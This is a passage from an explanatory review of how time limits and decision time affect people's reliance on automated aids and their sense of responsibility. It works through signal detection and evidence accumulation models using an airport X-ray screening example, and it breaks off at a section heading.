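# Decision time and action time in work with automated aids: effects on reliance and on judgements of responsibility

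## What are decision time, action time and reliance?

An automated aid is a system that gives a person an alarm, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the final decision to that person. Examples include warning lights on a flight deck, alarms in an industrial control room, software that marks suspicious spots on medical scans, and the AI advisers that doctors and judges now consult. People often use these aids under time pressure. With less time, a person may follow the aid more closely, or less, and may also feel less responsible afterwards for the outcome. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on the first effect, while work on the second is recent and limited. Both lines of research use the same terms, but not always with the same meanings.

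### One decision on a timeline

Take an officer at an airport X-ray machine. A bag enters the tunnel, its image comes up on her screen, and at the same instant the aid draws a red frame round a dark shape near the zip. She looks at the shape, decides that someone should open the bag, and presses the key that sends it to the search table. Suppose the clock runs like this:

| Seconds | What happens |
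|---|---|
| 0.0 | The image and the red frame appear |
| 5.0 | She has made up her mind |
| 5.5 | She has pressed the key |
| 8.0 | The bag passes the diverter, and the key no longer has any effect |

Decision time runs from the moment the information is available until the person has chosen, which takes five seconds here. Action time is the time needed to carry out the choice, here half a second. The time budget runs from the first cue until action would come too late. Here it is eight seconds, so she has two and a half to spare.

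The longer the action takes, the less time is left for deciding. This hardly matters with a key press, but if she had to walk over and lift the bag off the belt, and that took six seconds, she would have two left to decide. The aid can also reduce her decision time. If the software needs three seconds to analyse an image before it draws a frame, she has five left, unless she starts without it.

An observer can't see when she makes up her mind. The computer logs her key press at 5.5 seconds, and that is her decision latency, the decision time as experimenters measure it, which includes a little movement. Experimenters also start the clock at different points. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee an automated system, timing ran from when participants first saw the available actions until they chose one, so it excluded time spent taking in information before that. In *Adapting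 to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had participants look for human figures in drone photographs while steering a marker on a second display. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and the reward for spotting a figure fell steadily from five points to zero during the trial. Switching between the displays took half a second, which was therefore included in a participant's detection time.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) divides the same period more finely. Following Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, it splits the joint work of person and machine into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. The first three take up decision time, and the fourth is action time. The paper's main example is two versions of a weapon system with a human operator. With the operator "in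 the loop", an attack goes ahead only if the operator authorises it; with the operator "on the loop", it goes ahead unless the operator aborts it. An operator who is still deciding when time runs out therefore prevents the attack in the first version and allows it in the second. An operator on the loop who agrees with the machine does nothing, so there is no key press to time.

### Time limits and time pressure

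A time limit is a fact about the situation, as when the bag is gone after eight seconds. Time pressure is the feeling of not having enough time, which a limit may or may not produce. The decision researchers Lisa Ordóñez and Lehman Benson say that a time constraint exists whenever a task has a deadline, but that it puts a person under pressure only if it causes stress and makes the person feel a need to cope with the shortage. An officer who needs five and a half seconds and has a minute may never notice the limit.

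*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* applied this definition in an experiment that gave people three, six or nine minutes to search the literature for the answer to a clinical question. An earlier study had found that searches took 6.1 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. From this, the experimenters estimated that the three-minute limit would create time pressure for 84% of questions, the six-minute limit for 50% and the nine-minute limit for 16%. These percentages are predictions based on typical search times, and how hurried people felt has to be measured separately.

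The calculation uses the ratio of the time a task requires to the time available. The officer needs 5.5 of the 8 seconds she has, a ratio of about 0.7. If the belt speeds up so that the bag is gone after five seconds, the ratio rises to 1.1, and she has to work faster, look at less or let the bag go. *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load* presents a model of air traffic control in which this ratio determines both controllers' reported workload and their performance. In *Operator work load*, a test of workload measures on a large interactive computer system, the ratio for each subtask was a significant and easily used measure, as were the operators' own ratings of time stress.

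It is less clear whether the ratio also captures how pressure feels. In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015) compared it with two other models. A difference model uses only the gap between the two times, so being two seconds short should feel the same on a six-second job as on an hour-long one, which is hard to believe. A relative difference model weighs the gap against the size of the times involved, and it fitted best, both for the group as a whole and person by person. Participants rated how much pressure they would feel on a task described to them by its two times, so the result concerns imagined pressure.

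People also differ in how they respond to deadlines. In *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, Maule and Summers (2016) review findings that people who try to examine every option feel more pressed by a given deadline than people who settle for the first acceptable one. In one experiment they review, a small subgroup accounted for all the missed deadlines, perhaps because they disregarded them. What people are told about the time available can also create pressure. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, people who were told beforehand that the allotted time was usually too short did worse at a laboratory gambling game than people who were told it was usually enough.

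The phrase "time pressure" in an experiment's title therefore calls for careful reading. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) set out to create it in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* by showing participants two timers, one counting down the whole session and one to encourage them to finish the current puzzle. Such a design controls the time limit and how visible it is. That participants felt pressure is an inference unless the experimenters also ask them.

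### Reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is how far a person's decision depends on the aid's output. Agreeing with the aid does not by itself show reliance, because an officer may have spotted the knife herself. Whether she relied on the aid's red frame depends on what she would have done without it.

Over-reliance is following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. Swaroop and colleagues describe over-reliance as agreeing with a wrong AI prediction, sometimes in cases the person might have got right alone. Researchers can count both errors trial by trial, but the counts can mislead about whether the person behaved sensibly. Suppose the aid is right about nine bags in ten and the officer, unaided, about seven. If she always follows the aid, she makes one mistake in ten, and that mistake counts as over-reliance. Yet unless she can see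 some sign that the aid is wrong about a particular bag, she would lose more correct answers than she gained by overriding it. Under a short time limit she has even more reason to follow the aid because, as Swaroop and colleagues point out, accepting a correct recommendation saves time. To tell whether more over-reliance in a hurried group is a problem, researchers therefore also need to know what happened to under-reliance and overall accuracy.

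Researchers who study alarms use "reliance" more narrowly, which often causes confusion. They follow a distinction that Joachim Meyer drew in 2001 and that Douer and Meyer (2019) restate in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. *Compliance* means dropping the current activity to respond when the alarm sounds. *Reliance* means getting on with other work while the alarm is silent, trusting it to sound if something is wrong. The two are partly independent, and different things affect them. For example, people learn to ignore a fire alarm that goes off every week, but they may still trust that there is no fire when it is silent.

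Compliance and reliance can each be blind or verified. Schuler and Yang illustrate this with a smoke detector. One person leaves the building as soon as it rings, which is blind compliance, and another first looks for fire or smoke, which is verified compliance. In their drone task, the aid announced "danger" or "safe". They computed blind compliance as the probability that, after a "danger" message, a participant reported a threat without opening the photographs. Blind reliance was the probability that, after a "safe" message, a participant reported no threat without opening them. By the last quarter of the session, blind compliance was 54% and blind reliance was 65%, with an aid that was right in 70% of its "danger" messages and 84% of its "safe" messages. Verification is the part of the behaviour that takes time, so the distinction matters to anyone who shortens the time limit.

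From here on, "reliance" broadly means dependence on the aid's output, whether an alarm, a silence, a diagnosis or a piece of advice. Where a finding concerns only alarms or only silence, "compliance" means responding to alarms and "reliance on silence" means leaving things unchecked while the alarm is quiet.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Two people can make the same number of mistakes for different reasons. One may be unable to tell harmless shapes from dangerous ones, while the other can tell them apart well enough but calls for a search at the slightest doubt. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, uses one quantity for how well a person can tell the shapes apart and another for how readily they call for a search.

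Douer and Meyer used a task that shows both. A participant plays a quality inspector and sees a rectangle. Rectangles from defective items are longer on average than those from intact items, but the two sets overlap, so a middling length could belong to either. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At zero, length doesn't help to tell them apart. At 1, an inspector who rejects every item longer than the midpoint between the averages catches 69% of the defective items and wrongly rejects 31% of the intact ones. At 2.3, the figures are 87% and 13%.

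The response criterion is the amount of evidence at which the person switches from one answer to the other, here the length above which the inspector says "defective". If d′ stays at 1 and the line moves half a standard deviation towards the short side, the inspector catches 84% of the defects and rejects half of the good items. She is no better at telling them apart, only readier to say "defective". The best place for the line depends on how common defects are and how serious each mistake is. In this task 40% of items were defective, and the inspector lost two points for missing a defect, lost one for rejecting a good item, and earned one for each correct answer. For someone working alone, this puts the best line exactly halfway between the average lengths of good and defective items.

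With an aid, a sensible person keeps two lines. She should need less evidence to reject when the aid shows red and more when it shows green. The gap between the lines shows how much weight she gives to the aid, and a person who keeps a single line is ignoring it. For an inspector with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2.3, Douer and Meyer calculate that the lines should be 3.9 standard deviations apart, which is close to always following the aid. If the two abilities are swapped, the best gap shrinks to 0.7.

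A short time limit could act on either quantity. It could blur what the person sees, lowering d′, or it could shift the lines.

### Kinds of responsibility, and an omission in a model

Role responsibility is the duties an organisation gives a person, such as deciding which bags to search. Causal responsibility is the person's actual contribution to what happened. Legal responsibility, or liability, is what a court can hold the person answerable for. Moral responsibility concerns whether the person deserves blame or praise. Subjective responsibility is the person's own judgement of their share in the outcome.

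A person's role and her causal contribution can differ greatly. The officer who presses the key whenever a red frame appears, and never otherwise, fills the whole role but contributes nothing of her own. Douer and Meyer warn that such a person may still face legal consequences for an outcome she barely influenced, and may blame herself for it. They use a model to predict a theoretical value of causal responsibility for someone who makes the best use of the aid, and they compute a measured value from what people did.

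Measures of subjective responsibility depend a good deal on the question asked. Douer and Meyer asked participants whether, for example, they had relied more on the system's indications than on their own abilities, which is close to asking for an estimate of contribution. In *Don't blame me*, participants rated the moral responsibility of the overseer, the system and its developer separately on a seven-point scale. Someone could sensibly judge that a person contributed very little but bears a lot of moral responsibility.

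Douer and Meyer's responsibility model, published in 2020, measures a person's share of responsibility as the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the aid's actions are known. The model takes the abilities of person and machine as given and, as Douer and Meyer write, "ignores temporal aspects". An officer with two seconds to decide therefore gets the same score as one with thirty if their sensitivity and criteria are the same. For future work, they propose studying the time a decision requires and how it affects a person's tendency to rely on automation. They also suggest extending the model to include the rate at which information passes through the system and the limits on how much a person can take in. In their first experiments, they did not vary the time available, and every rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds.

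## Why would less time change how much a person uses an aid?

An airport officer who has half as long at the X-ray screen gets a poorer look at each bag. She may also decide on less evidence, or accept the aid's verdict without looking. Psychologists have theories about each of these effects. In all of them, a hurried person may rely more on a good aid, but the theories differ on whether the extra reliance is sensible and on what would happen if the aid were poor.

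### Less time means weaker evidence

People who answer faster make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The usual explanation is that the senses gather information a little at a time, and each sample is partly noise. If the officer glimpses a dark shape four times, any signal that it is a knife adds up to four times its size in a single glimpse. The noise only doubles, because it differs from one glimpse to the next and partly cancels. Her sensitivity, d′, is therefore twice what a single glimpse would give her.

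If the glimpses come at a steady rate, d′ grows with the square root of viewing time, so halving the time divides d′ by 1.41. An officer with a d′ of 2.0 after nine seconds would have a d′ of 1.41 after four and a half. On a training set in which half the bags hold a weapon, her unaided accuracy would fall from 84% to 76%.

The square-root rule is an assumption, and real tasks depart from it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reviews earlier experiments in which people without an aid judged whether two faces matched. In one, accuracy was about 60% when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds, and close to 90% both at two seconds and with no limit. Under the square-root rule, accuracy would have kept rising after two seconds. In another, novices and professional facial examiners both did worse with two seconds than with thirty. The effect of a shorter limit on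 accuracy thus depends on the task and on how much of the time people were using. Without a limit, the average participant in such tasks answers after five or six seconds, so cutting the limit from twenty seconds to ten may reduce accuracy very little.

People can also choose how to trade speed against accuracy. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants gathered information step by step to identify a hostile ship, and those who took more steps were more accurate (a correlation of 0.47).

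The trade-off concerns only the person's own evidence. A prediction about reliance also needs a rule for combining that evidence with the aid's output.

### The contingent-criterion model

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin worked out where a sensible user of an aid should place her two lines, one for bags with a red frame and one for bags without. Researchers call this the contingent-criterion model because the line, or criterion, depends on what the aid has just shown. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe it as the most common account of how people use yes-or-no aids.

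The calculation is simplest in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the bag holds a weapon. Zero means fifty-fifty, positive values favour a weapon, and independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose an aid is right on 90% of both dangerous and harmless bags, half the bags hold a weapon, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. A red frame then makes the odds of a weapon nine to one, which is 2.2 in log odds. Without a frame, the log odds are −2.2.

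Her own look at the bag adds x times d′ to the log odds, where x is how dangerous the bag looks, measured in standard deviations from the point halfway between the average harmless bag and the average dangerous one. She should call for a search whenever the total is above zero, which means when x is above −2.2/d′ after a red frame and above +2.2/d′ without one. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment on diagnostic aids, gives the same rule, dividing the logarithm of the odds by the person's own d′. The smaller her d′, the less each step in x adds to the log odds, and the further the threshold has to be from zero.

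With nine seconds and a d′ of 2.0, the lines lie 2.2/2.0 = 1.10 on either side of zero. When the aid is right about a bag, her own evidence lies, on average, 1.00 to the aid's side of zero (half of d′), and she disagrees only if it falls past the line 1.10 to the other side. That line is 2.10 standard deviations from the average, so she disagrees on 1.8% of such bags. When the aid is wrong, her evidence lies, on average, 1.00 to the side opposite the aid's, which is 0.10 short of the line, so she overrides the aid on 46% of those bags.

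| | 9 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Her own d′ | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Distance of each line from zero (2.2/d′) | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| She agrees when the aid is right | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| She overrides when the aid is wrong | 46.1% | 19.9% |
| She agrees, all bags | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| She is correct, all bags | 93.0% | 90.9% |

The last two rows combine the two above them, weighted by how often the aid is right. At nine seconds she agrees on 0.9 × 98.2% + 0.1 × 53.9% = 93.8% of bags, and is correct on 0.9 × 98.2% + 0.1 × 46.1% = 93.0%.

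In a thousand bags the aid makes 100 mistakes. With nine seconds she lets 54 through and wrongly overrides the aid 16 times, for a total of 70 mistakes. With four and a half seconds she lets 80 through and wrongly overrides it 11 times, for a total of 91. In both conditions she makes the best possible use of what she can see, but an experimenter who counted only over-reliance would see it rise by nearly half and might conclude that hurry had made her careless. Under Douer and Meyer's model, her share of responsibility would also be smaller with the shorter limit, because her answers follow the aid more closely.

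Suppose instead that she kept her nine-second lines when the time was cut. She would catch 35 of the aid's mistakes instead of 20, but she would also wrongly override it 32 times and make 97 mistakes in total instead of 91. She would agree with the aid on 93.3% of bags, almost the same as before. In this example, then, weaker evidence by itself hardly changes how often she agrees, and agreement rises only because she moves her lines.

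The figures depend on the aid's errors being independent of hers. Both may miss a knife hidden behind a laptop, and she would then catch fewer of the aid's mistakes than the table shows. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, make the same assumption, and also assume that an alert doesn't change how well the person sees. They mention an experiment that casts doubt on the second assumption, perhaps because people look more carefully at whatever the aid has flagged.

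Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how well a person and a yes-or-no aid can perform together. If each has a d′ of 1, their best combined d′ is about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person has a d′ of 1, their best combined d′ is 2.06, barely better than the aid alone. If an officer's aid is already better than her, giving her less time widens the gap between them and leaves her less to add.

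### People move their criterion too little

Experiments have repeatedly found that people adjust their criteria in the right direction but not far enough. This habit predates automated aids, and it also appears when signals become rarer or one kind of mistake has worse consequences. Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from factory inspection, dental images and military target detection. Researchers call the habit "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the criterion.

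Bartlett and McCarley measured the shortfall in three experiments with 36 to 40 participants each. Participants saw squares of random blue and orange dots, with 52% of one colour and 48% of the other, and said which colour was more common. On half of the test trials, an aid gave its answer a second before the picture appeared. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time. The picture stayed up until they answered, so there was no time limit.

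Working alone, participants had a d′ of about 2, like the officer with nine seconds. The aid raised it by about 0.5, and the best possible use of the aid would have added another 0.65 to 0.75. The gap between participants' two lines was about 1.3 standard deviations in every experiment. The differences that Bartlett and McCarley report imply an ideal gap of 2.6 to 2.8, so participants moved their lines about half as far as they should have. They did no better when the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was than when it gave only a verdict. Scoring their right and wrong answers with points didn't help them reach the ideal either.

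Suppose this result applies to the officer, and she moves her lines half the ideal distance. With nine seconds, she is correct on 91.3% of bags, a little better than the aid alone at 90%. With four and a half seconds, she is correct on 88.5%, and would do better to follow the aid on every bag. She agrees with the aid on 87.8% of bags with nine seconds and 89.1% with four and a half, so her reliance rises a little, but by much less than the lost time warrants.

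Nobody varied the time limit in those experiments, but a hard task weakens a person's evidence much as a short look does. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants did a detection task of varying difficulty, with and without a diagnostic aid of varying reliability. Aided performance fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. If short viewing times act like difficulty, hurried people would rely too little on a good aid, whereas the usual worry is that time pressure makes people rely on aids too much. The shortfall may be larger in realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searching X-ray images used their aid much less efficiently than participants in abstract tasks.

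### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

The contingent-criterion model leaves out time. In it, the person makes a single observation, compares it with a criterion and answers. Evidence accumulation models represent how the decision develops over time, so they can predict how long an answer takes as well as what it is. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* describes their use in air traffic control, driving, medical and forensic image reading, and maritime surveillance.

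In these models, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the person then answers. Three quantities matter most. The drift, or accumulation rate, is how fast evidence for an answer builds up, and it is higher when the picture is clear. The threshold is how much evidence the person requires. The starting point is how much evidence for each answer the person has before looking. The models also add a fixed time for seeing the picture and pressing the key.

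A deadline could act on any of these. The simplest idea is that people lower their threshold and so answer sooner, on less evidence. The threshold may also fall while they are deciding. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a study of drivers deciding whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car, most drivers took longer to answer when the car was further away. With a fixed threshold they should have answered faster, because a large gap is clear evidence for turning. The researchers reproduced the drivers' behaviour by letting the threshold fall as the car came closer. According to *The time-course of distractor-based activation modulates effects of speed-accuracy tradeoffs*, experimenters who ask people to hurry have also found changes in drift and in the time the movement takes.

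Advice could also act in several ways, for example by giving the recommended answer a head start. Suppose the officer answers once she is 95% sure, which is a log odds of 2.9. A red frame from the 90% aid supplies 2.2 of this before she has looked. She then needs only 0.7 from looking at the bag to call for a search, but 5.1 in the other direction to let it through, so she will be slow to override the frame. If a deadline makes her settle for being 90% sure, the threshold drops to 2.2, which the frame alone supplies. She would then follow every frame without looking at the bag, although her standard has fallen by only five percentage points.

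Advice might instead change the drift throughout the decision, or lead her to set a different threshold. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues tested which of these happens in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Their 24 participants each made 2,400 judgements about whether two aircraft on a simulated radar display would pass too close to each other. An aid recommended an answer on half of the trials. It was wrong on one trial in ten, chosen at random.

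| | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy without aid | Time with aid | Time without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

The times are averages for correct answers, and the trials without an aid are comparable ones.

The researchers fitted a model in which each answer has its own accumulator, and the first accumulator to reach its threshold decides the response. Advice could speed up the recommended answer (excitation) or slow down the other one (inhibition). They found mostly inhibition, with an estimated effect ten to thirteen times the uncertainty of the estimate, compared with two to three times for excitation. Thresholds barely changed. They found no support for a version of the model in which advice changed the thresholds, which is mathematically the same as a head start.

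A person who uses advice in this way still needs evidence from the display to decide, because slowing one answer cannot trigger the other. The aid therefore saves no time. Participants took about as long with correct advice as without any, and they took nearly half a second longer to override wrong advice than to make the same judgement unaided. Strickland and colleagues therefore warn that imperfect aids may be a poor choice where time pressure is high. If so, a time limit short enough to cut off decisions would cut off overrides first. The experiment did not test this. Participants had eight seconds, usually needed about two, and failed to answer on only 0.17% of trials.

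The reward scheme may also have shaped the result. The penalty for accepting a wrong recommendation was nine times the penalty for rejecting a correct one, and the instructions warned participants that it would be substantially larger. By the contingent-criterion calculation, an ideal person who had the same unaided accuracy and counted all mistakes equally would have been correct on 98% of trials when the aid was right and 63% when it was wrong. Participants were correct on 94% and 73%, so they relied on the aid less than this ideal person would have, as the larger penalty encouraged them to.

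In a later experiment with the same kind of task, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022, *Automated decision aids*) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. With the less reliable aid, participants mostly treated the advice as in the earlier experiment. With the more reliable one, they accumulated evidence directly from the advice, and those who did so more also reported more trust in the aid. Direct accumulation can speed up an answer and, if strong enough, trigger it. A deadline should therefore increase reliance most when the aid is highly reliable, because the advice can then supply most of the evidence needed to reach a lowered threshold.

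The threshold can also depend on the source of the advice. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked participants to look for bone fractures in X-rays, with advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a person. Participants took longer when the advice came from the algorithm, which the model attributed to a higher threshold, with no difference in drift or prior preference. The result held whether the human adviser was supposedly a layperson or an expert radiologist. People who need more evidence when the advice comes from an algorithm would be especially affected by a deadline that leaves too little time to collect it.

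### Following the aid to save effort

The models so far describe a person who weighs the aid's output against her own evidence. A person may instead use a heuristic, or rule of thumb, such as "if there's a frame, search the bag". The rule takes hardly any time or effort, so it should become more attractive as time runs out. Stephen Rice and David Keller found that time pressure increased reliance, and they attributed the increase to this kind of switch to a more intuitive strategy.

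Time pressure is also stressful, and the stress itself could cause the switch. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, tested stress without a time limit. Eighty participants, mostly serving members of the US military, guessed the next number in a sequence, saw an AI partner's choice and then gave a final answer. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Half of the participants first took a standard stress test, which raised their anxiety scores and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Stress had no overall effect on how often participants adopted the AI's choice when it differed from their own. This makes the shortage of time itself the likelier cause, though a sample of this size could miss a modest effect.

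McGuire and Bernkopf also found that participants took longer to reject the AI's choice than to accept it, mainly when they knew that correct answers earned money. They interpreted the delay as a sign of more deliberate thinking. The accumulation models also predict slow rejections, so the delay is consistent with both accounts.

There are other signs that people sometimes don't weigh all the information they have. Kneeland and Houpt, in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, mention earlier research suggesting that people may rely on the aid alone even when they have other information. Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which people listened for a sound while a light signalled when it was likely. Most of the time the listeners gave the light too little weight. When the light was highly accurate, they seemed to stop listening closely and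 went by the light, although the sound alone was still the better guide.

Looking at less information can also be reasonable. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants took an average of 15.9 steps with an aid and 20.0 without, and were more accurate with it. They stopped sooner because they needed less information, as an accumulation model would predict for someone who starts closer to a decision.

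Deferring on some trials could also explain why criterion shifts look too small. If the officer follows the aid blindly on some bags and ignores it on the rest, her answers will lean towards the aid on average, and an analyst who fits two lines to them will find a gap. Bartlett and McCarley make the general point that, under the contingent-criterion model, any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid will produce such a gap. Of the simple strategies they compared with their participants, following the aid with a probability equal to its accuracy, 93% in this case, came closest to participants' sensitivity. But it predicted a much wider gap than participants showed, so it can't be the whole explanation.

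In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tested whether people defer to an aid or use its advice to shift their criterion for reporting a signal. Participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present, at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model was a mixture, in which a person chooses at random on each trial between deferring and shifting the criterion. If that is right, a deadline could increase reliance by raising the share of trials on which people defer, even if they never learn to set their criterion better.

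### Observations that would separate the explanations

The agreement rate alone doesn't show how an officer uses the aid. The ideal officer with four and a half seconds agrees with the aid on 96.9% of bags and catches 20% of its mistakes. An officer who deferred on about nine bags in ten and judged the rest entirely on her own would have the same agreement rate but catch only 8% of the mistakes.

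To find out why a person relies more on an aid when time is short, experimenters can measure her unaided d′ separately at each time limit. Half the gap between her two lines, multiplied by her d′, gives the weight she places on the aid in log odds. For the 90% aid the ideal weight is 2.2 at every time limit. If her weight stays at 2.2 as the limit shortens, weaker evidence explains all of her extra reliance. If it rises from 1.1 towards 2.2, hurry has corrected her underuse of the aid, and if it rises above 2.2, hurry has made her trust the aid too much. The calculation uses the gap because a deadline can also move both lines together. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure made participants more reluctant to report a target but did not make them more dependent on the aid.

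When the aid fails to mark a bag, an officer who has shifted her thresholds will still override the aid if the bag is plainly dangerous, but will give way if it is doubtful. An officer who defers to the aid will miss plainly dangerous bags nearly as often as doubtful ones. To tell the two apart, experimenters could also plant a few unmistakable weapons that the aid fails to mark and count how many get through under each time limit.

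Lowering the aid's reliability would also test the rule of thumb. If the aid were right on only 60% of bags, the ideal weight would drop from 2.2 to 0.4, and a sensible officer would rely mostly on her own judgement even when rushed. An officer who follows the aid to save effort would still follow it under a short time limit, and her accuracy would suffer far more than with the 90% aid.

Response times help show which part of an accumulation model changes. If advice works as a head start, it should affect the fastest answers most and slow ones less, whereas a change in drift acts throughout the decision. Telling these apart takes many trials from each person. When there are too few to fit a model, Strickland and colleagues suggest looking for the pattern they found, in which correct advice raises accuracy, and wrong advice lowers it and slows people down.

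An experiment can also separate the effect of seeing the bag only briefly from the effect of having to decide quickly. One group would see the bag for four and a half seconds and then have as long as they liked to answer, while another would have to answer before the picture disappeared. If reliance rose equally in both groups, the weaker evidence would be enough to explain it. A larger rise in the second group would suggest that they had lowered their threshold or used a rule of thumb.

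## How do experiments control and measure time in aided tasks?

An experimenter testing whether the airport officer relies more on her aid when she has less time must decide how to limit her time, when to show her the advice and which of her actions to count as reliance. Experimenters who make different choices can reach opposite conclusions about the same officer.

### Deadlines and free pace

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants had either five or ten seconds for each bag. The next bag appeared when an on-screen countdown reached zero. The experimenters assigned the time limits at random, so they could attribute differences between the groups to the limit. However, a fixed deadline doesn't show how long people would have taken without one, and it cuts off their slowest answers.

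In free-paced tasks, people take as long as they like and the computer records their response times. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, where people made predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, with advice from a language model. This design shows which cases take longer, but it can't show how a shortage of time affects people, because they choose their own speed. Someone who answers quickly may be careless or may be good at the task.

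Measured decision time also depends on when the clock starts. Some of Marusich and colleagues' participants saw only the model's prediction, and their clock started when it appeared. Others also got a written explanation that came up word by word, and their clock started when the text was complete. The participants who got explanations could read and think before the timing began, so equal latencies in the two groups wouldn't mean equal decision times.

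A recommended time limit is a compromise between the two designs. Swaroop and colleagues gave participants a 60-second timer for each logic puzzle. The digits turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero. The timer then counted into negative numbers, and participants could still answer. This design yields an answer to every puzzle, but some people will ignore the timer.

With any of these designs, the experimenter has to ask people whether they felt hurried. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), a study of a strategy game with AI advisers, players said afterwards whether 30 seconds per decision was too short, reasonable or more than enough. A single question at the end gives only an overall impression, and the limit may have hurried some decisions but not others.

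### Who gets which limit

The luggage experiment gave different people different time limits. Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports two experiments in which every participant worked under two time limits while searching a simulated medical image for target letters. The limit changed from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other.

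Testing each person under every condition removes differences in skill from the comparison, so the experimenter needs fewer participants, but habits carry over from one condition to the next. Swaroop and colleagues first ran four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers, and found that after a timed block people kept hurrying in the next untimed one. They therefore ran a second experiment in which each person worked for 20 minutes under only one condition.

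When the time limit changes from trial to trial, people have less chance to settle into a hurried routine, so the design isolates the immediate effect of the limit. But it doesn't resemble airport screening well, because a screener knows that the next hour will be busy. Blocks of trials with the same limit are more realistic in this respect, and they let people develop a strategy for each limit.

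### When the advice arrives

In the luggage experiment, the advice came before the raw information. A red or green circle appeared for half a second, followed by a cross for a second and a half. Then the bag appeared and timing began. Participants could therefore form an expectation before timing began, and even under a tight limit, seeing the advice used none of their allotted time.

In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), participants saw the advice and the raw information at the same time. They had two seconds to say whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, while an avatar above the shape recommended an answer. Reading the advice therefore used up decision time, as it would for an officer who sees an aid's red frame at the same time as the bag.

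Swaroop and colleagues tested a condition in which participants solved the puzzle alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This design shows what a person thought before the advice, but it also makes them do all the work first and commit to an answer, so its results may not hold for people who see the advice at the start. The label "AI-before" in this study can be confusing, because it refers to a different condition that showed the advice together with the puzzle.

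The experimenter must also decide which activity to limit. Some of the face-matching experiments limited the time for looking. Swaroop and colleagues used a timer to recommend a further 20 seconds for responding to the advice after the first answer. This limited the time for deciding, since people had already studied the puzzle. Cao and colleagues, whose work they cite, varied when in the decision the time pressure began. In the luggage experiment, the bag vanished at the deadline, which limited looking and deciding together, so the results can't separate the two effects.

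### Making time expensive

A second task can take up participants' time without a deadline on the decision. In Schuler and Yang's drone task, participants had to stop steering a marker to open the photographs and check the aid's message. Control room operators similarly have to neglect something else to check an alarm. But with a second task, the experimenter doesn't control decision time, and a participant who checks less may trust the aid or may just care more about steering.

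Experimenters can also set a total time limit and pay people for each item. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) gave people five minutes to classify 30 distorted pictures and paid them for each correct answer. For each picture, participants could accept the aid's label with one click or go to another screen and choose from 16 categories themselves. Solving a picture themselves left them less time for the others.

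In this design it can pay to accept worse advice than one's own judgement. Holstein and colleagues work out when. Let γ be the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost in time and effort of solving an item alone. If the aid is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, accepting pays at least as well as solving when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

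Suppose a correct answer earns six pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the time needed to solve a picture is worth 1.2 pence. The last term is 1.2/6 = 0.2, so a person who would be right on 80% of pictures alone should accept the advice of any aid that is right on at least 60%. Many of the resulting errors would count as over-reliance, even though accepting the advice was the most profitable choice.

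The design also produces unequal amounts of data, because not everyone finishes all 30 items. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose averages were more precise. When they added a bonus for solving pictures independently, some participants chose to solve a picture but entered the aid's answer and collected the bonus. The measure of reliance did not count these cases, because it was the share of items on which participants accepted the aid's answer without trying to solve the picture.

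### Measuring reliance from the answers

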